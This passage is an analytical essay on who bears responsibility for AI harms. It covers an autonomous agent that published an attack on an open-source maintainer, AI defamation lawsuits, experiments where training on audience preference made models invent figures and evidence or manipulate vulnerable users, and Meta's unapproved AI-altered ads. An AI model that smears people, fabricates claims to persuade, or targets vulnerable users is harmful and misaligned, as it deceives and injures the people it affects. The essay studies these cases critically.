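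The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite error. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the system and the organisations behind it. One example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' mistakes, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

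Matthias fears that nobody will be blamed, while Elish fears that the wrong person will be. Both connect blame with control, so applying their arguments means asking what each party could have known and changed.

The operator could have held blog posts as drafts, taken away the agent's power to publish, or shut it down. That control means Matthias's responsibility-gap argument does not fit the case, even though the agent could rewrite its own personality file, the model behind it kept changing, and the operator could not have predicted this article. Rathbun produced a version of the same argument in a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes. It wrote that a boss can discipline or dismiss a subordinate, and asked what an operator can do to an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". An operator can also delete the machine, as this one did a few days later.

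The operator was not a moral crumple zone either. Elish's pilots had responsibility without adequate control, but Rathbun's operator chose not to use the control they had. Sam, the salesperson in the payroll example whose name was on an email Sam had never seen, fits Elish's description much better. So would an employee who has to approve hundreds of drafts an hour and is blamed for the one that goes wrong.

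The model developers are harder to judge, partly because nobody has established which model wrote the article. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites. But an agent may reach the same result through steps that look harmless separately, such as reading a contributor's record, drafting a blog post and publishing a file. Developers can foresee that some users will connect their models to publishing tools, so they share responsibility for how readily a model makes unfounded accusations against a named private person. They had much less power to stop this article. The operator switched between different companies' models, so each company could see only part of the agent's activity, and a developer cannot switch off a model that people have downloaded.

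OpenClaw's makers chose the defaults, including a standard personality file with instructions for agents to have opinions, to be "resourceful before asking", and to rewrite the file as they learned who they were. Two commenters on Shambaugh's blog, Nenad N and Curtis, objected that this text was the only safeguard and that nothing else would block an action. Both were advertising their own agent software, but they were right. An approval step built into the software would have held the article as a draft, whatever the personality file contained. Dania Durnas of the security company Aikido, whom Shambaugh also quotes, thinks that OpenClaw cannot be made safe and remain useful: "It's only useful when it's dangerous." If so, its makers knew they were exposing strangers to a risk. They could not recall the software from the hundreds of thousands of computers that already had it, so they are mainly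 responsible for its design and the warnings that came with it.

GitHub hosted both the discussion and the agent's blog. It had no reason to know about the article until somebody complained, and could then have taken the page down. But Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account, because he wanted a public record of what had happened. Victims of false articles don't always want them removed, and a host that removes one without asking may destroy evidence.

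### "I did not write it"

Not having written or ordered the article is a good defence against the accusation that the operator set out to smear Shambaugh. It is a much weaker defence against negligence, which roughly means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm to other people. The operator didn't need to foresee this exact article. They had told the agent to blog about its dealings with people on GitHub and to handle criticism without asking, so a hostile post about someone who rejected its work was one of the first problems to expect.

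The operator's best reply is that the personality file was mild. The blogger Theahura, quoted by Shambaugh, calls it "a very tame configuration", and telling an agent not to be an asshole is at least a sensible instruction. Perhaps no reasonable person would have predicted an attack from reading that file. But if ordinary instructions can lead to an attack, writing sensible ones is no substitute for checking what the agent produces. Checking would have taken almost no extra effort here, because the operator had asked for a blog in order to read it and could have read each post before it was published instead of afterwards.

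The operator's conduct over the next six days is harder to excuse than their conduct in the first two hours. After the agent linked to its article, it told the operator about the negative feedback, and the operator replied, "you should act more professional". From then on the operator had good reason to read the article, and they could have removed it, since they later posted their own statement on the same blog. The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. The operator has not explained why, though Shambaugh suspects that they were too interested in their "social experiment" to end it.

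The operator could have taken the attack down without having written it. Matthias's argument doesn't excuse the operator either, because it concerns behaviour that nobody could predict, and by this time the agent had already acted. Even the operator's apology, as quoted by The Decoder, was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

### How courts have treated false statements by AI systems

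Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to other people, that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a private person must generally prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. These tests depend on the speaker's care or knowledge, so they are hard to apply when a model produced the words. Plaintiffs have therefore mostly sued the companies behind the models. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) quotes an argument for doing so that compares the companies to Frankenstein, who cannot make a murderous monster and then claim to have had nothing to do with it.

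The early results favoured the companies. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* reports that the court relied heavily on context, since OpenAI had warned users about inaccurate answers and the journalist had the real complaint and established within about ninety minutes that the output was false. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies*, a law firm's review from June 2026, found that early suits were struggling, especially where the company had posted disclaimers or the plaintiff could not prove harm.

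Some readers, however, don't check what they read. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued after an AI platform falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the company alleges that customers saw the statement and stopped doing business with it.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google's chatbot falsely linked him to sexual assault and a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes Adams as calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law", though she applied ordinary precedents at this stage. Her ruling means only that Starbuck's claims could succeed if he proves them. Starbuck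 had also sued Meta over a chatbot's statements, but he and Meta settled within four months, so no court ruled on who was responsible.

James Keene's suit against Google bears more directly on the duty to stop a known harm. Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that the AI summaries in Google's search results falsely described him as serving a life sentence. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint from October alleges that the false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them. If he proves this, Google will find it difficult to present the later statements as unforeseeable errors.

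German courts have gone further. A Munich court held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely connected two publishers with scams, and Google is contesting the ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that by October two German courts had treated such answers as the platform's own speech. Under that approach, a company cannot defend itself by pointing out that no employee wrote the answer.

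All these defendants are companies whose systems answer users' questions. Rathbun's operator has more in common with Willie Laney Jr., who runs a celebrity-gossip channel on YouTube and faces a lawsuit in Maryland. According to ABA Journal's *If you can't shake it off, demand it be taken off*, the complaint alleges that Laney used an AI-generated voice to help hide his identity and did nothing about false information after learning of it. A University of Tennessee coach's defamation case is also testing how the law treats AI-generated content. Any suit against Rathbun's operator would raise the question in the title of Satterfield's *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (2026).

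Such a suit would avoid some of the problems Walters had. Rathbun posted its article publicly without being asked a question, and many readers evidently believed it. But the most hurtful passages concern Shambaugh's motives, and American law generally protects opinions that rest on facts the reader can check. The agent even introduced its theory as opinion, writing "Here's what I think actually happened". Its central factual claim, that Shambaugh had rejected the code because an AI agent submitted it, was true. Shambaugh would have a better case over the invented details, if they were serious enough to damage his reputation. He would also have to identify the operator. He found a few clues to their location and background but kept them private because he did not think a witch hunt would be productive.

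## An experiment in training models on what audiences prefer

Sage and MJ Rathbun's operator used language models without changing them. A company selling something can go further by recording which messages worked and training the model on that record. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested how this kind of training affects honesty. They found that it made models more persuasive and, in most of their comparisons, more likely to mislead. Their most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of one model's posts. That change is real, but some of their other headline figures are much weaker.

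The Moloch of the title was a god said to have demanded child sacrifice. According to *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, the title takes the name from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. The essay is about races to the bottom, in which each competitor does what helps it win and everyone ends up worse off. If lying increases sales, for example, honest sellers may have to lie too or go out of business.

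### How the experiment worked

The experiment used two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The prompts included instructions to be accurate as well as persuasive. The sales prompt, for example, included an instruction to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

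For each source text, the model wrote two versions of a message, reasoning privately before each. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played 20 members of the public, who read both, commented on them and chose one. These personas came from a dataset of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The version most of them preferred became a training example.

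The simpler of the two training methods is rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which discards the losing version and trains the model to produce the winner. It minimises this quantity, called the loss:

L(RFT) = −E[ log π(w | a) ]

In this formula, *a* is the source text, *w* is the winning message together with the reasoning that led to it, and π(w | a) is the probability that the model writes *w* given *a*. E means the average over all training examples. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write *w*, whether or not *w* is true.

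The second method, text feedback (TFB), also uses the audience's comments:

L(TFB) = L(RFT) − λ E[ Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂) ]

In the added term, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, tᵢ is what audience member *i* thought of them, and the sum covers all 20 members. The term's weight is λ, which El and Zou set to 1. Adding the term trains the model to also predict what each member will think. Members' comments may show which phrase won them over, which their votes alone can't show. One training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, so cost would not deter many companies.

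### Gains and harms

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on the test texts. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table gives the results for sales misrepresentation and invented figures as percentages.

| Model | Sales: wins | Sales: misrepresentation | Elections: wins | Elections: invented figures | Social media: wins | Social media: invented figures |
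|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 50.0 | 0.91 | 50.0 | 5.70 | 50.0 | 1.66 |
| Qwen, RFT | 50.1 | 1.43 | 52.4 | 6.97 | 55.4 | 3.97 |
| Qwen, TFB | 50.5 | 1.27 | 53.0 | 7.23 | 57.5 | 4.79 |
| Llama, untrained | 50.0 | 2.28 | 50.0 | 5.08 | 50.0 | 7.78 |
| Llama, RFT | 56.3 | 2.41 | 54.2 | 6.41 | 52.8 | 6.64 |
| Llama, TFB | 55.9 | 2.60 | 54.9 | 6.41 | 52.4 | 5.53 |

El and Zou use "disinformation" for what would more accurately be called invented figures. They had GPT-4o check whether a message contained any number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. This test would miss a made-up quotation and would flag a correct figure that the model writing the message had learned elsewhere.

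The clearest harm is in Qwen's social media posts. After training with text feedback, about 49 of the 1,024 posts contained invented figures, compared with 17 before. GPT-4o graded the posts three times, and the results hardly changed. In one case, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, but the trained model's post said 80. The harm is not inevitable, since the share of Llama's posts with invented figures fell from 7.78% to 5.53% while its posts became slightly more popular.

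Populist language also increased, from 26.7% to about 30% of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23.0% to as much as 25.0% of Llama's. The test covered phrases such as "fight for the people", which many readers would not consider harmful and need not be false. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts also became more common but stayed below 2%.

The headline figure for sales, a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, comes from Llama with text feedback, whose misrepresentation rate rose 0.32 percentage points, from 2.28% to 2.60%. In a million pitches, about 26,000 would be misleading instead of 22,800, so 3,200 more people would be misled if each pitch went to one person who believed it.

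However, the experiment cannot establish that those 3,200 pitches would exist. In a test of 1,024 products, an increase of 0.32 percentage points is about three pitches. In two of its three rounds of grading, GPT-4o flagged 26 pitches from each model. The whole increase comes from the other round, in which it flagged 18 from the untrained model and 28 from the trained one. In a sample of this size, chance alone could easily shift the rate by half a percentage point.

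The abstract also combines results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain under text feedback with a 22.3% rise in disinformation and a 12.5% rise in populism. Both of those increases come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4%. Only the social media figures all come from a single model and training method.

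El and Zou also report the gains in percentage points above an even split but the harms as relative increases, which makes the harms look larger by comparison. Llama's share of sales contests won rose from 50% to 55.9%, a relative gain of about 12%, which is close to the 14% rise in misrepresentation. El and Zou kept the same figures in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Julian, an editor who commented on Language Log, mocked the "spurious precision" of 188.6%. He was right that the decimal place is unwarranted, but the data do support a near-tripling.

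### How selection can favour falsehood

The simulated shoppers saw only the two pitches, without the product description, so they could not tell whether a detail was invented. For example, the description of a Garmin watch case did not mention silicone. The untrained model's pitch made no claim about the material. The pitch after rejection fine-tuning mentioned "high-quality materials", and the one after text feedback mentioned "soft and flexible silicone material". A shopper has good reason to prefer the more specific pitch, since people who give details usually know the product. But training on that preference rewards invented details as much as true ones.

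Even a modest preference can have a large effect if the process repeats. Suppose that 2% of a model's pitches contain an invented detail, and that such a pitch beats an honest one 70% of the time. When the model writes pitches in pairs, about 2.8% of the winners will contain an invention. If the model learns to match the winners exactly and the company repeats the process, the share reaches 3.9% after the second round and 41% after the tenth. Nobody has to want this. The seller wants sales, the shoppers want a useful description, and the training copies whatever the shoppers chose. (El and Zou ran only one round.)

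This also explains why telling the model to be truthful did not prevent the problem. Both versions were written with this instruction in the prompt, and the audience could not tell which one had obeyed it. Whenever a version with an invented detail won, the training made the model more likely to invent details even when the prompt told it not to. A model follows instructions only because earlier training taught it to, and further training can weaken that habit. The habit would last only if obeying the instruction affected which version won.

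The same problem can occur without retraining if an agent keeps the wording that gets more replies, as a political advertising agency run by AI models could do. When a company trains on real clicks, as Meta does for advertising, the clicks also don't measure whether the advertisement was true.

But falsehood explains very little of the gain in sales. Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 points, and the additional misleading pitches would account for less than 0.2 of those points even if every one had won its contest. In social media, invented figures could account for at most about a fifth of Qwen's gain. The trained models must have won mostly by other means, and the falsehoods were largely a by-product. "Bargain" is a misleading name, at least for the sales results, because a seller who threw away every pitch that GPT-4o flagged would still have won at least 54.7% of contests with the rest.

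### The test with real people

The obvious objection is that the experiment used film characters played by a language model instead of real customers. DeepLearning.AI's *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* calls the small number of simulated personas a significant limitation. El and Zou acknowledge that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own style.

They therefore showed real people 49 pairs of sales pitches, each with one pitch from the untrained Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback. After removing two participants who failed attention checks, they had 925 choices from 38 people, and 520 of those choices, or 56.2%, favoured the trained model. If people had no preference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 6,400 tries. That calculation treats all 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, so the evidence is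 somewhat weaker than those odds suggest. The 56.2% is close to the 55.9% from the simulation.

This is good evidence that the gain in persuasiveness is real, but almost none about deception, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been misleading. Also, nobody spent any money. Real customers can look up a product, return it or leave a bad review, and a company that trained on those responses might get a more honest model.

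The evidence of harm thus depends on GPT-4o's judgement. Human checkers agreed with it on 18 of 20 sales pitches, ten of them misleading and ten acceptable. Ten acceptable pitches are too few to show how often GPT-4o flags an honest pitch by mistake. That error rate matters a great deal because GPT-4o flags only two or three pitches in a hundred.

### Other audiences and larger models

El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more persuasive, but the harms were less consistent. Populism and misrepresentation increased on average, while the rate of invented figures in campaign statements did not change and dangerous encouragement became slightly less common. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% with text feedback, and it was higher in all three rounds of grading.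 This consistent increase is better evidence for deceptive marketing than the 14% figure in the abstract.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on real people, a set of experiments with 76,977 British adults in which models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers trained two Llama models, one of them about 50 times larger than the Stanford model, to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations. This method closely resembles rejection fine-tuning, yet it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and did not make the models measurably more persuasive. Some of the conversations came from GPT-4o, so the models may have picked up a stronger model's accuracy.

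In a different method, the system generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This moved opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that telling the larger Llama model to use made-up information led it to make more inaccurate claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive. Making more factual claims did increase persuasion, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise attributes the advantage of AI systems over skilled human persuaders to supplying more information quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive set-ups made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate.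 This is more than six inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The inaccuracy rate may rise because a model that has to keep making specific claims runs out of true ones.

Average rates can also hide who gets deceived. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when just 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A company that checked a random sample of messages could easily miss the manipulation.

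Pleasing falsehoods also have sources other than training on approval. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' long-term well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that optimising for short-term approval can produce flattery. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined open models after each stage of training and found that flattery appears to arise mainly in the earlier stages, when models learn from general text and example answers. Similarly, 7.78% of Llama's posts contained invented figures before any audience had voted.

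The strongest evidence that rewarding persuasion can produce lies comes from *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). The study used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training shifts it towards those that score best. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and an instruction to be honest about it. Its score was the increase in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

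When the juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, the untrained models invented about one piece of evidence per trial. After 100 training steps, they invented more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub, although the trials in the collection took place between 1674 and 1913. Larger models might learn to invent more plausible evidence. Wei and colleagues trained none with more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The juror was also unusually gullible. In at least one version of the experiment, its prompt stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true.

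Some of these inventions were apparently mistakes rather than lies. When asked whether claims they had invented were true, the models often said yes, and did so more often as training went on. This resembles AI Village, where agents made up endorsements without ever writing down a plan to deceive. But when Wei and colleagues taught the models to recognise invented evidence almost perfectly, the models still used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded during training. Some models correctly noted in their reasoning that a tactic was forbidden and then used it anyway.

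Changing the score worked much better. The researchers deducted points for each forbidden tactic that a checking model found, which cut the number of such tactics by more than half. In these trials, unlike in the sales experiment, greater honesty made the models substantially less persuasive than they would have been without the penalty. Training with the penalty increased the smallest model's effect on the juror by 27%, compared with about 75% when it was trained for persuasion alone. The penalty worked better against coercion, such as telling the juror what to believe, than against false or distorted evidence.

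## Meta's automated advertising and the advertiser's responsibility

El and Zou trained their models on the votes of simulated shoppers, while Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has trained one on the clicks of real people. Meta sells advertising space and increasingly also writes the advertisements, alters the pictures and chooses who sees them. In its published test of the click-trained model, advertisers still had to select every text. Since then, several brands have found pictures running under their names that they say they never approved. These cases raise a question about honesty, because customers take an advertisement as a statement by the brand even when nobody at the brand has seen it.

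### Turning clicks into a score

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests other versions of an advertisement's text. The advertiser can ignore the suggestions, edit them, or run up to five texts at once, and Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing ones more often. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), all of whom work or have worked for Meta, describe how they trained AdLlama, a new model for this tool, in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

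The tool's original model, released in November 2023, was trained to imitate sample advertisements, whether or not they had drawn any clicks. But Meta also had records of how well different wordings performed, because advertisers had long tested several handwritten texts for the same advertisement. The picture and the target audience stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute a difference in click rate (the share of views that lead to a click) to the wording. They formed about 7 million pairs from texts with at least 2,000 views each, and marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as the winner.

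From these pairs they trained a reward model, which is a program that gives any text a score. Let r(x, y) be the score of text *y* written in response to request *x*. The reward model's estimate of the chance that one text gets a higher click rate than another is:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

The formula gives two options with equal scores a 50% chance each of winning, and gives an option with a one-point lead about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the recorded winners as closely as possible. On pairs that were not used in training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

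The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama to maximise the average of this quantity:

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀) − α · length(y)

The KL term measures how far the model, π, has moved from the starting model, π₀. The last term penalises long texts, which AdLlama otherwise tended to write, and α and β weight the two penalties. Even with these penalties, after a certain number of steps the scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers used a second reward model and a small set of human ratings to decide which version to keep.

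### What the test measured

The test ran for ten weeks from 16 February 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half of them, chosen at random, got AdLlama, and the rest got an improved imitation model. AdLlama raised the click rate from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per thousand views. The relative increase was 6.7%, but the published standard error is compatible with an increase anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

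Advertisers with AdLlama also created more variations, 19.9 each compared with 16.8, although they did not create more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The added variations also gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the wider choice rather than better writing.

Advertisers had to select each generated text before it could run, which was a form of per-action approval. The model's training did not take those selections into account. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future version could give more weight to texts that advertisers are likely to select. The model would then learn to write what advertisers approve, producing fewer exaggerations if they reject them and more flattering claims if they let those through.

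The score does not depend on whether a text is true. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, a guide for software developers, includes the sample advertisement "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price". The suggested alternatives include "an unbeatable price" and "high-quality options". The original supports neither claim, and a model given only the text cannot check whether another shop sells the television for less.

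A click counts the same whether the reader buys the television and likes it, sends it back, or leaves the shop's website after two seconds. Jiang and colleagues regard purchases as the true goal but found them too rare to give a steady signal. Purchases would not reveal deception either, since people who have been deceived also buy things. The researchers report nothing about accuracy, regret or complaints, so their test cannot show whether AdLlama learned to mislead, as some of El and Zou's models did.

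### How much Meta has automated

In May 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described a future in which a business states its objective and connects its bank account. He added that "you don't need any creative", the industry's word for pictures and text (PPC Land, 2026). According to Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026), Meta hoped to reach that point by the end of 2026, but the marketers interviewed thought it was much further off.

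By late 2026 Meta had automated most of the work of placing advertisements and some of the work of making them. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Advantage+* that the advertiser still supplies an objective, a budget, a country and materials. Meta's system then selects who sees which version, where, and at what price. PPC Land reports that this has been the default for sales, app and sales-enquiry campaigns since 2025.

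*Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) announced in July that any developer with a Meta app could connect an outside AI application that creates and adjusts campaigns. An advertiser's own agent could therefore have Meta's models generate an advertisement without a person writing any of it.

Meta's instructions to developers suggest that a person checks every generated picture. The February 2026 version of Meta's *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative* lists 20 kinds of alteration, from adjusting brightness to generating a new background. It describes only one, fitting pictures to the available space, as on by default. If an advertisement uses AI-generated features, the advertiser has to create it paused, look at previews and then activate it.

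Even when advertisers can preview an ad, the preview can be incomplete. Meta can translate a video's voiceover from English into Spanish, but the advertiser hears only the first six seconds before publication. Meta generates the full version afterward, so the advertiser approves the rest of the translation before it exists and cannot edit it later.

People who use Meta's ordinary advertising software describe a different default. Hayley Owen of the agency Deutsch told Marketing Brew that finding newly activated features was like playing Whac-A-Mole. Meta told the publication that since March 2026, when an advertiser refuses creative changes, it has applied that choice to later campaigns instead of opting them back in by default. This is an improvement, and Meta's statement also confirms that the changes had been on by default.

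Advertisers can refuse other parts of the automation. Meta says it doesn't penalise them for doing so, but it may mark a campaign with many manual settings as "Advantage+ off" and prompt the advertiser to turn automation back on. Advertisers can ban particular words from generated text, but PPC Land found no documented equivalent for pictures, such as a way to stop software from redrawing the product. A report in Meta's software compares generated pictures with the originals, but only after people have seen both.

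### Pictures the brands had not approved

In June 2026 the American outdoor retailer REI ran an Instagram advertisement for a bicycle made by Van Rysel. The bicycle had a second pair of handlebars coming out of the saddle, illegible writing on the frame and a missing crank arm. REI said that Meta had "auto-enrolled us in an AI personalization tool" that altered a supplier's photograph. The advertisement stayed up for about a week while people mocked it online. According to TechSpot, Van Rysel confirmed that the original photograph came from its own shoot and said that it had not made any later images. This supports REI's account of the alteration, but REI is the only source for the claim that Meta enrolled it automatically.

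Parisi (2026), in *Meta is auto-generating AI ads for its advertisers*, reports that customers of the British tights company Snag complained about odd pictures in its ads, including one of a woman with three legs. According to Snag's founder, Brie Read, Meta's software had also made larger models thinner and replaced Black models with white women, although Snag had opted out of every AI feature it could find.

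The likely cause was a separate setting for experiments. A Meta spokesperson told Marketing Brew that the company tests AI changes on "a small share of ad impressions" and that advertisers can opt out in their account settings (*Meta's AI push has made its way into ad creative*, 2026). Jon Loomer Digital, an advertising blog, puts the share at under 5%. Read told Parisi in February that Meta had switched the feature off for all advertisers. In April, however, the spokesperson still described the tests in the present tense, and Marketing Brew reported only that Meta had stopped them for Snag.

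Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider, describes how Meta replaced the best-performing picture of the menswear company True Classic, a young man in a matching fleece set, with an AI-generated one of a grandmother in an armchair. The generated picture ran for several days before customers told the company.

Nobody has published figures on how often this happens. The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* reports that Business Insider later spoke to eight advertisers and agency executives, who all said that cleaning up after Meta's AI had become routine. eMarketer's *Meta’s AI ad tools are creating new risks for marketers* adds that some had found that software faults had switched features on, and that one executive said most of their 15 clients had been affected. Eight people are a tiny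 sample given that nearly 2 million advertisers use Meta's generative features, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters. Ashley Banks of the agency Iced Media told Parisi that she had not seen other cases of AI-generated advertisements going out without the advertiser's consent.

At REI, Snag and True Classic, members of the public noticed the problem before the company did. They noticed because the pictures were absurd or plainly out of character. An ad showing a product in slightly the wrong colour or with a pocket missing might have run unnoticed for months.

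### Who is speaking

Brands have long used agencies to write their advertisements and sometimes actors to speak the words. Somebody at the brand still approves the result, and that approval makes it the brand's statement. When Meta's software alters an advertisement and nobody reviews the new version, that approval is missing, but readers still see the brand's name and assume the company endorses the advertisement.

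Readers can't tell from Meta's labels whether a brand has checked an advertisement. Meta puts an "AI info" notice in the three-dot menu, and sometimes beside the word "Sponsored", but acknowledges that not all advertisements made with its generative tools will have one. The notice shows only that AI was involved, which is also true of many pictures that brands have carefully checked.

Meta's position is that the advertiser is responsible for everything published in its name. A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that the company's terms require advertisers to review what the AI produces, and in the June 2026 version of its developer guide, Meta still disclaims any warranty that generated text and pictures are accurate. There are good reasons for this position. The advertiser knows the product and receives the customer's money. If advertisers could escape responsibility by blaming a tool,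 careless companies would have a reason to prefer unreliable tools.

But a duty to review ads makes sense only if the brand can review them. Snag could not inspect alterations it didn't know about and had tried to prevent. Blaming Snag for them would make it a moral crumple zone, Elish's term for someone who is blamed for a system they could not control.

Making the platform responsible for whatever it generates would fix that problem. Meta decided to try experimental pictures on real customers, and it could change a bad default for every advertiser at once. According to Snag, some of its own advertising budget paid for the tests. But Meta does not know whether a television's price is unbeatable, and an advertiser who selects "unbeatable price" has made that claim, even if the software wrote it. If Meta alone were responsible, a seller could enter a false product description, or pick the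 most exaggerated suggested text, and blame the software.

Meta and the advertiser should both be responsible, but for different things, because if they share responsibility for everything, each can wait for the other to act. Responsibility should depend on who decided on the change. A brand that selects a text, or knowingly lets Meta publish without review, should answer for the result as if it had written it. When Meta changes a picture without the brand's informed agreement, Meta should answer for the message it has published under the brand's name. Failing to notice a setting does not count as agreement, especially when settings can turn back on automatically.

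Customers, however, should not have to find out whose software made a misleading picture. Once a brand knows about the picture, it should withdraw it, correct it publicly and compensate anyone who bought something because of it. The brand can then try to recover the cost from Meta. The later section on laws covers whether the law divides responsibility this way.

On this view, Meta bears most of the blame for REI's bicycle, but REI should have looked at its advertisement sooner. Snag was right to tell its customers on Facebook that the strange advertisements were not its work, but the post could not help people who saw an altered picture and never read the explanation. The advertisements harmed shoppers as well as Snag's reputation, because shoppers look at the model's body to judge how tights will fit. Read told Marketing Brew that if a picture shows nothing real, "you're effectively scamming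 the customer".

Dividing responsibility this way requires a record of what ran and who turned on which feature, and Meta holds most of that information. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes a public library of all advertisements currently running. Meta keeps those about politics and social issues for seven years, even after they stop running, but doesn't promise to do the same for other advertisements. A customer misled last month by an advertisement that has since stopped running may have no way to prove it. In AdNews' *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*, an industry source named Halter asks for sensible remedies: showing advertisers what will change, letting them protect essential parts of a picture, and making sure that people see the version the advertiser approved.

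### Small firms and sceptical buyers

Jiang and colleagues argue that tools like AdLlama could help small and inexperienced businesses, which cannot afford marketing experts. Walk-Morris (2026) reports in *Meta debuts AI agent for small businesses* that Meta has also begun offering small businesses its AI agent, Muse, for everyday tasks. The benefit is plausible, since Dana, the bakery owner in the payroll example, could get five decent ad texts in a minute, which until recently would have required an agency.

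There is little evidence that small firms gain more than large ones. Nearly half of the advertisers in the AdLlama test had low budgets, but the 6.7% is an average across all of them. Part of any gain may also disappear once competitors use the same tool, although advertisers would still save time.

Meta's broader claims are harder to check because Meta measures the results itself. PPC Land cites a Meta figure of 22% better returns on advertising spending. It also reports a study estimating that the automated campaigns caused only 17% of the purchases Meta credited to them, and that the rest would have happened anyway. Both figures could be right, since they measure different things. But an advertiser who relies on Meta's numbers alone may be paying for a lot of sales it would have made without the advertisements.

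Small firms are also the least able to check what the software produces. REI is a large retailer, and its advertisement still ran for about a week. Halter complains that when automation is unreliable, the time a company saves on production goes into checking instead. An owner with no time to write an advertisement has little time to inspect 20 altered versions of it. The small-business argument therefore supports tools that suggest a few texts and leave the decision to the advertiser, as AdLlama did, but it gives no reason to enrol anyone automatically.

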